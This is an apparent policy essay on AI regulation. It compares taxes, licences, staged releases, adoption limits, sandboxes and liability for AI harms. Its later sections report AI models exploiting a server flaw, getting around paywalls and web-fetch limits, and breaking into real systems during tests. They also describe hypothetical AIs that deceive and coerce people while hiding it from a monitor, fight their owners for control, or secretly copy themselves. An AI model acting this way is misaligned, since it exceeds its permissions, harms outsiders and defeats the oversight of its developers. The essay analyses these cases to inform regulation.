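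Now suppose the government charges the developer for all the harm after it happens. If the developer shares society's estimate, it expects to pay $1,000 per user and does not release the model. Assuming the developer can pay, this ex-post tax adds N × h to its costs, which makes its decision rule the same as the planner's. The government does not have to forecast the harm, because it sends the bill afterwards.

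But if the developer believes the harm is only a twentieth of what society expects, it expects a tax of $50 per user. It releases the system and looks forward to a profit of $50 per user, while society expects a loss of $900. The difference of $950 is what Guerreiro and colleagues' formula gives:

(N + χ) × (society's estimate of h − the developer's estimate of h)

If society is right, the developer will regret its decision when the bill arrives, but by then the harm has happened.

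The government could multiply the tax by 20, so that this developer expected to pay $1,000 after all. But the higher rate would also apply to developers with accurate beliefs. One whose system does $20 of harm per user would expect a tax of $400 and withhold the system, even though its benefits exceed its harm by $80 per user. No multiple would stop a developer that is certain its system is harmless.

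### Taxing the expected harm

The government can avoid relying on the developer's forecast by charging in advance for the harm the regulator expects. Under this ex-ante tax, the developer owes $1,000 per user at release, so it cannot profit from a full release however optimistic it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that this leaves two gaps. First, an optimistic developer underestimates its own share of the harm, but in the example that share is less than a tenth of a cent per user, so the error hardly matters. Second, in a limited release, where a developer first gives a model to a few users to learn about its harms, some developers will include too many users because they are too confident that the results will be good.

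To see how much this matters, suppose society thinks there is a 10% chance that each user does $10,000 of harm in total and a 90% chance that the system is harmless. The developer puts the chance of harm at 0.5%. These beliefs give the same averages as before, $1,000 and $50. Suppose also that the two periods count equally, and that the chance of learning the truth from a limited release is the square root of the share of households that take part. (Guerreiro and colleagues use a more general formula of this kind.)

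Society would do best with a test on 2,500 households. The test costs society $900 per user, or $2.25 million. It has a 5% chance of revealing the truth, which is worth $90 million on average because there is a 90% chance that a release worth $100 million can go ahead. The expected gain is therefore $4.5 million, twice the cost. The optimistic developer thinks the release is almost certain to go ahead, so it would test on about 3,060 households. The larger test would reduce society's net gain of $2.25 million by about $25,000. With the ex-post tax, the same developer would skip the test and release the system to all 1 million households, at an expected loss to society of $900 million in the first period.

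In this example the ex-ante tax comes very close to the optimum, but it does worse when society and the developer disagree more about the risk. If society thought there was a 50% chance of $2,000 of harm per user and the developer saw no risk, the developer would test on four times as many households as it should, which would cancel the whole gain from testing.

Charging optimistic developers a higher rate would correct the tax, but the regulator can't observe what each developer believes. If it asks, a developer can lower its bill by claiming to be more worried than it is. The regulator therefore has to set one rate for everyone, so the most optimistic developers run tests that are too large and the least optimistic run tests that are too small.

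Guerreiro and colleagues write in their abstract that Pigouvian taxes "fail to achieve the first-best outcome". For ex-ante taxes, this failure affects only the size of the test. They show that a tax in the second period can produce the right decision whatever the developer believes. The regulator charges nothing if it expects the system to do more good than harm, and otherwise takes all of the revenue. The regulator therefore decides whether the product can be sold, which makes the tax in effect a licence.

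### Limited release, then a decision

Their preferred policy has two stages. First, the regulator either permits a full release or limits the number of users. Later, it reviews the results and either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the example, the regulator would let 2,500 households use the system. It would then approve the system for everyone if the test showed it was harmless, and keep it off the market if the test revealed harm or was inconclusive.

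The regulator does not need to know what a developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a test at least as large as the regulator allows, and they all test on as many people as the limit permits. A developer more worried than the regulator would test on fewer, but the model excludes that case.

In return, the regulator has to judge what the system is worth to its users, just as it had to know the owner's costs to license the factory. In the example, a regulator that wrongly valued the system at $10 per user would allow about 21 test households and almost certainly learn nothing. The regulator also needs to know how quickly a larger test improves the evidence, which nobody knows for a new kind of model.

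The policy's success also depends on whose beliefs count. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the planner's beliefs, so in their model an optimistic developer is wrong by definition. In practice the developer may be right. If the developer's estimate of $50 in harm per user is correct, blocking the system costs society $50 for each user it would have had. If the regulator's estimate of $1,000 is correct, permitting the release costs $900 per user. A full release would be worthwhile only if an observer were about 95% sure that the developer's estimate was the correct one. A regulator who might be wrong can therefore still be justified in blocking a full release, but the threshold depends on the numbers. Where the expected benefit is large and the two estimates are close, an overcautious regulator could easily do more damage than an optimistic developer.

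The tests must also produce information. In the model, a successful test gives the developer and the regulator the same public signal, which reduces their uncertainty. But a real AI system may behave well with a few thousand users and badly elsewhere. Limited release also makes sense only if the test can't do irreversible harm. If it can, the best policy in the model is to approve or forbid the system at the start.

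Regulators have used the approach in other fields. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Developers sometimes restrict releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues regard as the kind of limited release their model predicts. That seems only partly right. In their model, an unregulated developer holds back only when its own expected losses exceed what it can charge, and a developer that suffers no more than a single household would almost never hold back. Anthropic presumably had much more at stake, including its reputation, or cared about the harm for its own sake.

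Approval can also deal with internalities, which are harms to users that they don't foresee. Suppose users will pay $100 for a system because they don't foresee $60 of harm it will do to them. Its true value to them is $40. If it also does $50 of harm to outsiders, releasing it does more harm than good, but a developer that pays a $50 tax still makes $50 and releases it. A regulator who reviews the system can count both kinds of harm before deciding whether to approve it.

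A tax can reproduce the whole policy if the rate is allowed to jump at a particular number of users. Under the schedule that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, a developer that tests on exactly the right number of users pays nothing, while one that chooses any other number loses its revenue from the test and everything it could hope to gain from what the test reveals. In the example, the tax would be zero at 2,500 users and ruinous at 2,501. Their argument against taxes is therefore an argument against charging a constant rate per user. To set the tax with a jump, the government would still need all the information it needs for a licence.

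### When a price does better

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, is the classic analysis of this choice. Weitzman asked whether a regulator who is unsure of a firm's costs should set a price or a quantity. Guerreiro and colleagues summarise his result as showing that a quantity limit is better when the firm's marginal costs are relatively flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large mistake in the quantity.

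The factory from the first chapter shows the opposite case. Each batch costs the owner $10 more than the one before, and each does the same $25 of damage. Suppose every batch costs $10 less than the regulator thought. With a $25 tax, the owner makes five batches, which is now the best number, while a licence for four forgoes a $5 gain. If every batch instead costs $10 more than the regulator thought, the owner makes three with the tax, while the licence allows a fourth that earns $20 and does $25 of damage. The tax does better both times because it lets the owner use information that the regulator doesn't have.

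AI may better fit the case in which Weitzman found that limiting quantity works better than a tax. Once a model exists, each additional user costs about the same to serve. Suppose a system is worth $100 to each user after serving costs, and its harm is trivial up to 10,000 users but severe beyond that, perhaps because criminals start to get access. A regulator could cap the number of users at 10,000, but a constant tax per user could not hold sales at that level, because the developer would sell to everyone if the tax were below $100 and to nobody if it were above.

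The economist Joshua Gans is more favourable to prices. His *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) models an economy that can develop two rival technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. People can discover the harm only by using the technology, so a ban also stops them from learning whether it is harmful. For example, if half of the economy uses a technology without any sign of harm, the estimated probability that it is harmful falls from 40% to 25%. Gans finds that liability after the harm does better than advance restrictions in many cases, because it makes companies consider possible harm when they choose what to develop and adopt. Guerreiro and colleagues add that ex-ante taxes also reach the optimum in his model, provided the government can set them freely.

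His results also suggest that a government should sometimes let research continue on a technology that may be harmful. Suppose each round of research adds $10 to a technology's value and the harm, if it exists, is $15. After one round the technology is worth $10, so society should abandon it if the harm appears. After two rounds it is worth $20, so society should keep it even then. More research on the leading technology can therefore act as a kind of insurance against having to abandon it, and a ban would prevent that research.

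The two papers disagree mostly because their assumptions differ. In Gans's model, everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues also find that ex-post taxes work in that case. Gans's main version also assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of one round of research. That could suit a technology that pollutes or spreads misinformation, but not a system that might kill millions of people, because no plausible amount of further research would make releasing it worthwhile once the harm was known.

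Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability and other ex-post charges work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and the authorities can enforce payment. But it is hard to tell whether a developer knows more or is just optimistic. When a developer says that a model is twenty times safer than the regulator thinks, it may have run tests that the regulator has never seen, or it may be overconfident. Its willingness to release the model is weak evidence of knowledge because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, the developers who most underestimate the risk are the most likely to release. A regulator could ask for the test results before deciding how much weight to give the developer's estimate, but under an ex-post tax the developer can release the model without showing them to anyone.

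## How fast to allow adoption while the harm is unknown

The two-stage approval policy has one test and one decision. But a technology that every industry can use spreads over years, so a regulator can keep adjusting the pace of adoption as evidence comes in. Economists disagree about whether not knowing the harm is a reason to slow adoption or speed it up. The answer depends mostly on where the evidence comes from and on whether people can stop using the technology if it turns out to be dangerous.

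### The case for starting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually strikes, and from then on each sector using the new technology does damage every year. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others can't. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

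Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster is mild evidence that it is safe. In the paper's numerical example, people initially estimate a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After ten years without one, the estimate falls to 13%.

A sector should switch once the extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster this year:

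new − old > μ × λ × η × [old / (ρ − g_old) + (δ − 1) × new / (ρ − g_new)]

Here "new" and "old" are what the sector would produce in a year with each technology. The estimated chance that the technology is dangerous is μ, the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster is λ (5%), and the chance that the sector is then stuck is η (50%). The bracket is the total cost of being stuck over all future years. It depends on the discount rate ρ (4%), the growth rates of the two technologies, and the yearly damage δ, which is one to five times the sector's output, depending on the sector. Both technologies start at the same level, and the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

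In year 30 with the slower growth rate, a sector that would produce $100 with the old technology would produce about $120 with the new one, a gain of $20. A sector whose damage is twice its output would lose about $13,600 in present value if it got stuck with the new technology. The chance of that happening that year is 5.3% × 5% × 50%, or about 0.13%, so the expected loss is $18. This is less than the $20 gain, so the sector should switch. A sector whose damage is three times its output has an expected loss of $29 and should wait.

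Applied to every sector and year, the rule gives this path:

| Years without a disaster | Estimated chance of danger | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up because the damage that society can tolerate rises as the estimated danger falls. When the estimate halves from 4% to 2%, the damage society can tolerate from a sector that switches roughly doubles. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows every year.

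### When faster progress means slower adoption

In the paper's most surprising result, shown in the last two columns of the table, the faster-growing technology should take almost 60 years to reach every sector, while the slower-growing one should take a little over 40. In year 30, the faster-growing technology would raise a sector's output by $72 instead of $20. But in a sector whose damage is twice its output, the expected loss would be $120 instead of $18.

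Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it would if a better language model wrote better disinformation. With damage growing at 3.8% a year and a discount rate of 4%, damage done a century from now counts 82% as much as damage done today. A short delay forgoes only a small share of the benefits, because nearly all of them also lie far in the future.

This result doesn't hold in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. In the model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster in those sectors. The result also depends on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. If the new technology improved by 3% a year, the same formula would give full adoption at about year 41, two years earlier than at 2.6%. Even at 3.8%, the first sectors should switch around year 9, compared with year 18 at the lower rate.

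The 40 and 60 years are illustrative figures, not forecasts for AI. The 20% starting estimate comes from doubling a survey figure for existential risk to allow for lesser disasters, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The worst disaster in the illustration costs a sector five times its output each year, and the economy continues. The argument for learning before committing is much stronger than the argument for any of these dates.

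### Why one tax does not fit every sector

Without regulation, firms switch too early because they count only the damage that falls on themselves. Suppose each firm acts as if the ratio of damage to output were the square root of its true value, so a firm whose damage is four times its output acts as if it were twice. With 2.6% growth, the last sector then switches around year 31 instead of year 43. A firm that bore none of the damage would switch as soon as the new technology was even slightly better.

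A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. A single rate may not work, because the sectors that harm outsiders most may suffer least themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

Suppose, in year 30, that a social media platform and a warehouse could each gain $20 by switching. These are their expected losses:

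| | Loss to the firm | Loss to society, including the firm | What society wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $7 | $40 | Wait |
| Warehouse | $18 | $18 | Switch |

Without a tax, both switch. A tax must exceed $13 to stop the platform, but any tax above $2 stops the warehouse. No single rate can therefore stop the platform and let the warehouse go ahead. A tax of $33 on the platform and nothing on the warehouse leads to the right decision in both cases.

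If separate taxes are impractical, the government can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others choose whether to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some such ban is always better than doing nothing, and that combining it with a tax is better still. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, and that is easier than estimating the damage in each. But a ban by sector depends on a model staying in the sector it was meant for, and a general-purpose chatbot that a warehouse is free to use can also write disinformation.

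### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives over time even if nobody uses the technology. They assume this for simplicity, and suggest that many misuses could be discovered without widespread adoption. The assumption fits some dangers better than others. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people design a virus, but it is hard to see how anyone would find out how chatbots affect schools if no school used them.

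Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models adoption over two periods. In the model, the chance of discovering a real danger equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first period.

Suppose that full adoption brings $100 of benefits a year and, if the technology is dangerous, does $300 of damage a year. The chance of danger is 40%, and there are two years, which count equally. Full adoption in the first year loses $20 on average, since the expected damage is $120. But it also shows whether the technology is dangerous. In the second year, there is a 60% chance that the technology is safe and earns another $100, and otherwise people stop using it. The expected total is −$20 + $60 = $40, so society should adopt at once despite the expected first-year loss.

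If people cannot stop, the same decision loses $20 in both years. And if a laboratory could find out the truth within a year without anyone using the technology, society should wait, because it would get the $60 without the $20 loss. The best policy for the first year in each case is:

| Where evidence comes from | Can people stop? | Adoption if the chance of danger is 25% | Adoption if it is 40% |
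|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Yes | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| Time alone | No | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Use | Yes | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| Use | No | Three-quarters | Nowhere |

At 25%, the technology looks worthwhile from the start, and the only reason to hold back is that people may be unable to stop using it later. At 40%, it doesn't look worthwhile except as a way to learn how harmful it is. Acemoglu and Lensman's economy is closest to the second row of the table, and Gans's argument for speed relies on the third, so both can be right.

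In general, when people can stop and learn only through use, full adoption is worthwhile if

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

where b is the yearly benefit, d is the yearly damage and β is the weight on the second year. (The January 2024 draft misprints the plus sign in the denominator as a minus.) In the example the limit is 50%, compared with 33% if nobody learned anything.

The argument stops working when the possible damage is very large. Raising the damage in the formula from $300 to $1 million would lower the limit to 0.02%. If the only evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself, people learn of the danger too late to prevent the harm by stopping. Gans writes mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* likewise lists misinformation,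 disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use.

Even for those harms, Gans's model of learning is optimistic, because it assumes that full adoption reveals the truth within one period. A chatbot's effect on pupils might take ten years to show up in their careers. By then, schools might have reorganised around the chatbot, which would move the case from the third row of the table to the fourth.

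Better defences can reduce the need to learn from adoption. If stronger security cut the possible damage from $300 to $150, adoption would be worthwhile at a 40% chance of danger even if nobody learned anything from it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them, so he isn't simply in favour of speed.

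### Limits that move with the evidence

Both models assume that firms and regulators see the same evidence, but a developer usually knows more than the regulator about its own AI system. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for a rule that works whatever the developer has learned privately. It assumes that development cannot be undone and that the firm will accept more risk than society would.

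Suppose society would continue only while the chance of danger is below 10%, but the firm would continue while it is below 40%. If tests raise the firm's estimate to 50%, it stops, and society would agree. But suppose the tests find nothing and the firm's estimate falls from 35% to 25%. The firm continues, sincerely more confident than before, although society would stop on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. It arises naturally when disasters are rare, because each month without one makes the firm a little more confident. A tax may not prevent it, since the firm can become just confident enough to pay the tax and continue.

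Their solution is an "adaptive sandbox". The firm pays no extra tax for going further until it reaches a hard limit, where it must stop regardless of what it believes. It can stop earlier if it finds something alarming. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop based only on its own evidence, and moves the limit as that evidence changes.

The rule gives the best worst-case result across all the ways a firm might learn and all the degrees of risk-taking in the model. But even a firm with excellent private evidence of safety has to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy. They defend it here because the harm could be extreme and because experts disagree so much. The 25th and 75th percentiles of expert estimates of AI's tail risks differ by a factor of about 100. A moving limit would also give developers a reason to share test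 results, because only evidence that reaches the regulator can raise the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) develop a related rule, an "adaptive speed limit" on how much a firm can scale up a technology in a given period. This would suit a danger that takes time to appear, because a firm could otherwise scale up to a generous limit before any evidence came in.

Real regulatory sandboxes offer little evidence about how well this approach works. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, found that financial sandboxes benefit participating firms, but that the available studies don't show whether they improve regulation or help anyone else. Real sandboxes also typically relax existing rules for participants, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's version puts a cap on firms that might otherwise have none. Supporters of AI sandboxes hope that regulators will learn by watching systems in operation, according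 to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Under the European scheme it describes, national authorities must report incidents and lessons every year, which could at least give regulators the evidence they need to adjust a moving limit.

### When harm depends on the number of users

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, the damage is proportional to how widely people use the technology, so a cap on adoption also caps harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit is more flexible because it can apply to research as well as release.

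Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing fits the simpler assumption fairly well. A criminal without access to a model can't use it to break into a hospital's computers, so fewer users should mean less misuse.

But the risk of misuse doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of users. Suppose one person in 10,000 is both willing and able to cause a disaster with a model. A random group of 2,500 users has a 22% chance of including at least one such person. With 10,000 users the chance is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%, so adding more users barely raises it. A small random test is therefore much riskier than its size suggests, and choosing the users carefully can matter more than limiting their number. However, a test with only trusted companies will reveal little about what criminals would do.

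Anthropic was also one of the heaviest users of Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model published on 7 April, reported heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other tasks in which the model takes actions by itself. A limit on customers does not affect that use.

### Harm before or outside a release

Some harm needs no customers at all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude during the company's own tests and work:

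- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and less serious than that of several earlier incidents.

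In four of those, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of the models was an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It had no customers, so a cap on customer numbers would not have affected it.

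Government testing carries the same risk. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These incidents show that testing can harm outsiders, though they give little indication of how large the harm could become. A simple way to account for this harm is to split the total expected harm into a fixed part, from developing and testing the model, and a part that grows with each user. If the fixed part is $5 million and each user adds $10, a release to a million people has an expected harm of $15 million. Limiting the release to 2,500 people reduces that to about $5 million, and cancelling it after the tests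 hardly reduces the harm further. To reduce the fixed part, a regulator would need rules that apply during development and testing, such as requirements for how developers isolate their tests and how much freedom they give models on the developers' own computers.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Both changes make accidents less likely, but they also make the tests less like the real world, so a developer may learn less about how a model treats real websites until customers start using it. Realistic copies of websites could recover some of that information, but only for situations the testers thought to copy.

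### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, even if doing so angers the people who rely on it. It can't withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) can keep running, copying and modifying the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the release of weights as one way a technology becomes irreversible.

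In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, with 2.6% growth, raising the chance of being stuck with the technology from 50% to 100% delays full adoption from about year 43 to about year 53. The illustration probably understates the problem for misuse, because a bank that learns an open-weight model is dangerous can stop using it, but a criminal who learns the same thing may value the model more.

An open release produces evidence quickly because researchers everywhere can examine the model, but by then it is too late to withdraw it. Releasing the model in a closed form first can provide some of the same evidence while the developer can still withdraw it. In the two-year example with a 25% chance of danger, publishing the weights immediately is worth $50 on average. Keeping the model closed for the first year, and publishing the weights only if it proves safe, is worth $100. At a 40% chance of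 danger, the closed trial is worth $40 and immediate publication loses $40.

Those figures depend on two assumptions that aren't quite true: that a closed model is just as useful for the first year, and that the trial reveals every danger. Some people need to run a model on their own machines, for example to keep medical records private, and they would lose a year of benefits. More importantly, people with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which customers of a closed service generally cannot do. A year without incident while the safeguards are on is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The developer would also have to test versions without safeguards, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5, but where the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

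## Liability when the harm may exceed what a company can pay

Approval before release and limits on adoption both require a regulator to forecast a danger that nobody has measured. Liability leaves that forecast to the developer, which has a reason to prevent any harm it expects to pay for.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs strangers $1 billion. A $3 million test would halve that chance and so save the strangers $5 million on average, which makes it worth running. But the developer will run it only if it expects to save more than $3 million in damages. What it expects to pay is

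chance of harm × chance that the victims win × the smaller of the damages and the developer's assets

| Situation | Expected payment without the test | Expected payment with the test | Does the developer run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always win and collect in full | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Victims win only half the time | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| The developer has only $400 million | $4 million | $2 million | No |
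| The accident leaves nobody able to sue | $0 | $0 | No |

A developer that can't pay for all the harm an accident causes has little financial reason to limit that harm. If a company with $400 million could cut the damage from $1 billion to $500 million, it would still go bankrupt, so it would save no money by doing so.

### Proving fault and causation

Negligence is hard to prove when experts disagree about what counts as reasonable care for an AI model. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American software companies have mostly avoided liability, partly because lawyers have struggled to define a standard of care and partly because customers sign contracts that disclaim liability. Those contracts don't bind a stranger harmed by the software, but the stranger still has to prove fault.

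In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would make it easier to sue a developer when its model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. If a model that was asked to book a flight emptied a stranger's bank account instead, the stranger could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

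Strict liability removes the question of fault, but victims still have to show who caused the harm. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. In many American states, a rule called joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full damages from any company that is legally responsible, which could then recover a share from the others. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains the rule in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan. If one of the responsible companies is broke, the victim could still collect the full damages from another.

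Some harms follow too indirectly from a company's decision for a court to hold it liable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese laboratories learn enough from them to catch up. OpenAI then rushes out a system with less care, and the system hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. Weil concludes that open-weight releases may need direct regulation.

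### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI offers chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families then sued, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or exposed children to sexual content. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The terms are confidential, and other cases were still open in June, according to Levine's *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026).

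Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, listing assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Lawsuits were part of the problem, but the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August and had spent $56.1 million on computing power since January, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

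In December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain other assets, for $20 million. Both figures come from Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

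It isn't clear what the families with open cases will get. The company is seeking to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer then normally wouldn't take on the lawsuits, and the families would have to share whatever is left of the sale proceeds after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. If $40 million remained and unsecured claims totaled $200 million, each claimant would get 20 cents on the dollar. The auction statement gives no figure for the families, and Bot Mutiny found nothing in the October filings it read about how the lawsuits would be treated. The families' lawsuits also named Google and Character.AI's founders, so some claimants may still have a defendant who can pay.

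Character.AI went bankrupt without a catastrophe. Most of its value disappeared while families were still suing, so even a company that looks rich when it does the harm may be poor by the time a court rules. The lawsuits did seem to have some effect, since after they began the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

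### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

If a company can't pay for a catastrophe, a court could instead charge it for near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could plausibly have been catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula for this in *Foom Liability*. He had in mind an AI that quickly improves itself far beyond human level and whose values change, while its owners notice nothing until it is too powerful to stop. Hanson argued that this scenario requires so many specific things to happen that cases where only some of them happen should be much more common.

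His formula for the damages is

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a minimum amount added to it, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
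- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

With H and M of $1 million each and F = 3, an accident with none of the signs costs the owner $2 million. Four signs raise that to $162 million, and all eight raise it to about $13 billion. Because of M, an incident that showed all eight signs but did almost no harm would still cost about $6.6 billion. Hanson would make this liability strict and require insurance to cover it. He later added that much of the money should go to a far wider group than the victims, which makes sense if everyone was at risk.

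Under the formula, a jury does not have to estimate the chance of extinction, but the amount owed does not depend on the size of that risk either. Two of the signs of danger, acting as an agent and doing a wide range of tasks, now describe many ordinary AI products. If both contributed to a $1 million accident and no other sign was present, the owner would owe $18 million. The outcome of a dispute over two further signs, such as whether the AI's values had "changed greatly", would change that amount by a factor of nine.

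Weil would base the charge on the risk itself. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans and the other AI system monitoring it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, and the jury awards them $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages (court-ordered payments beyond the victims' loss), which comes to $20 million for each participant.

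That sum is right only if a near miss was certain to happen. If there was just a 10% chance of one, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the total has to be

(chance of catastrophe × loss) ÷ chance of a near miss that leads to a judgment

or $20 billion in this case. In the interview with Filan, Weil likewise describes spreading the cost of the catastrophic risk across the cases in which victims can collect.

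Weil's method works only if the company can pay this larger sum. A company worth $50 billion could pay $20 billion, but it couldn't pay the $100 billion it would owe if near misses were rare enough. The release in the earlier example, which put 340 million lives at risk, had an expected cost of $3.4 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay that even if a near miss were certain. The method can therefore extend liability to some catastrophes too big to compensate, but not to the very worst ones.

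American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages reach a high multiple of the compensation, and in Weil's example the multiple is 200. He points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. But part of the limit on large multiples comes from the Constitution, so a state can't repeal it.

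Weil accepts that estimating the risk would be hard, but says regulators have to do it too, and earlier, before any failure has revealed something about the danger. He also argues that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction. That would be true if companies could always pay. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. The average award is right, but a company worth $2 billion would pay only $1.1 billion on average, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

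### When no warning comes

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely, because a developer that expects a system either to work or to cause a catastrophe has little to fear from punitive damages. He sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be unlikely, and Hanson's argument about partial failures supports him. But both assume that dangerous systems will fail visibly. In Weil's example, the AI gave itself away over a single clinical trial, and he notes that a system with longer-term goals might have waited for a better opportunity. More capable systems may be better at waiting, so near misses could become rarer as the danger grows.

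Developers might also hide near misses. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on them to discover those risks.

Large punitive damages would give companies more reason to hide incidents. Suppose a company finds that its model secretly copied itself to a stranger's server and did $50,000 of damage, and a court would charge the company $2 billion for the risk of a catastrophe. If the company says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out. Staying silent would then cost $400 million on average, compared with $2 billion for reporting the incident. To remove the incentive to stay silent, a court would have to charge at least $10 billion for a hidden incident, which many companies couldn't pay.

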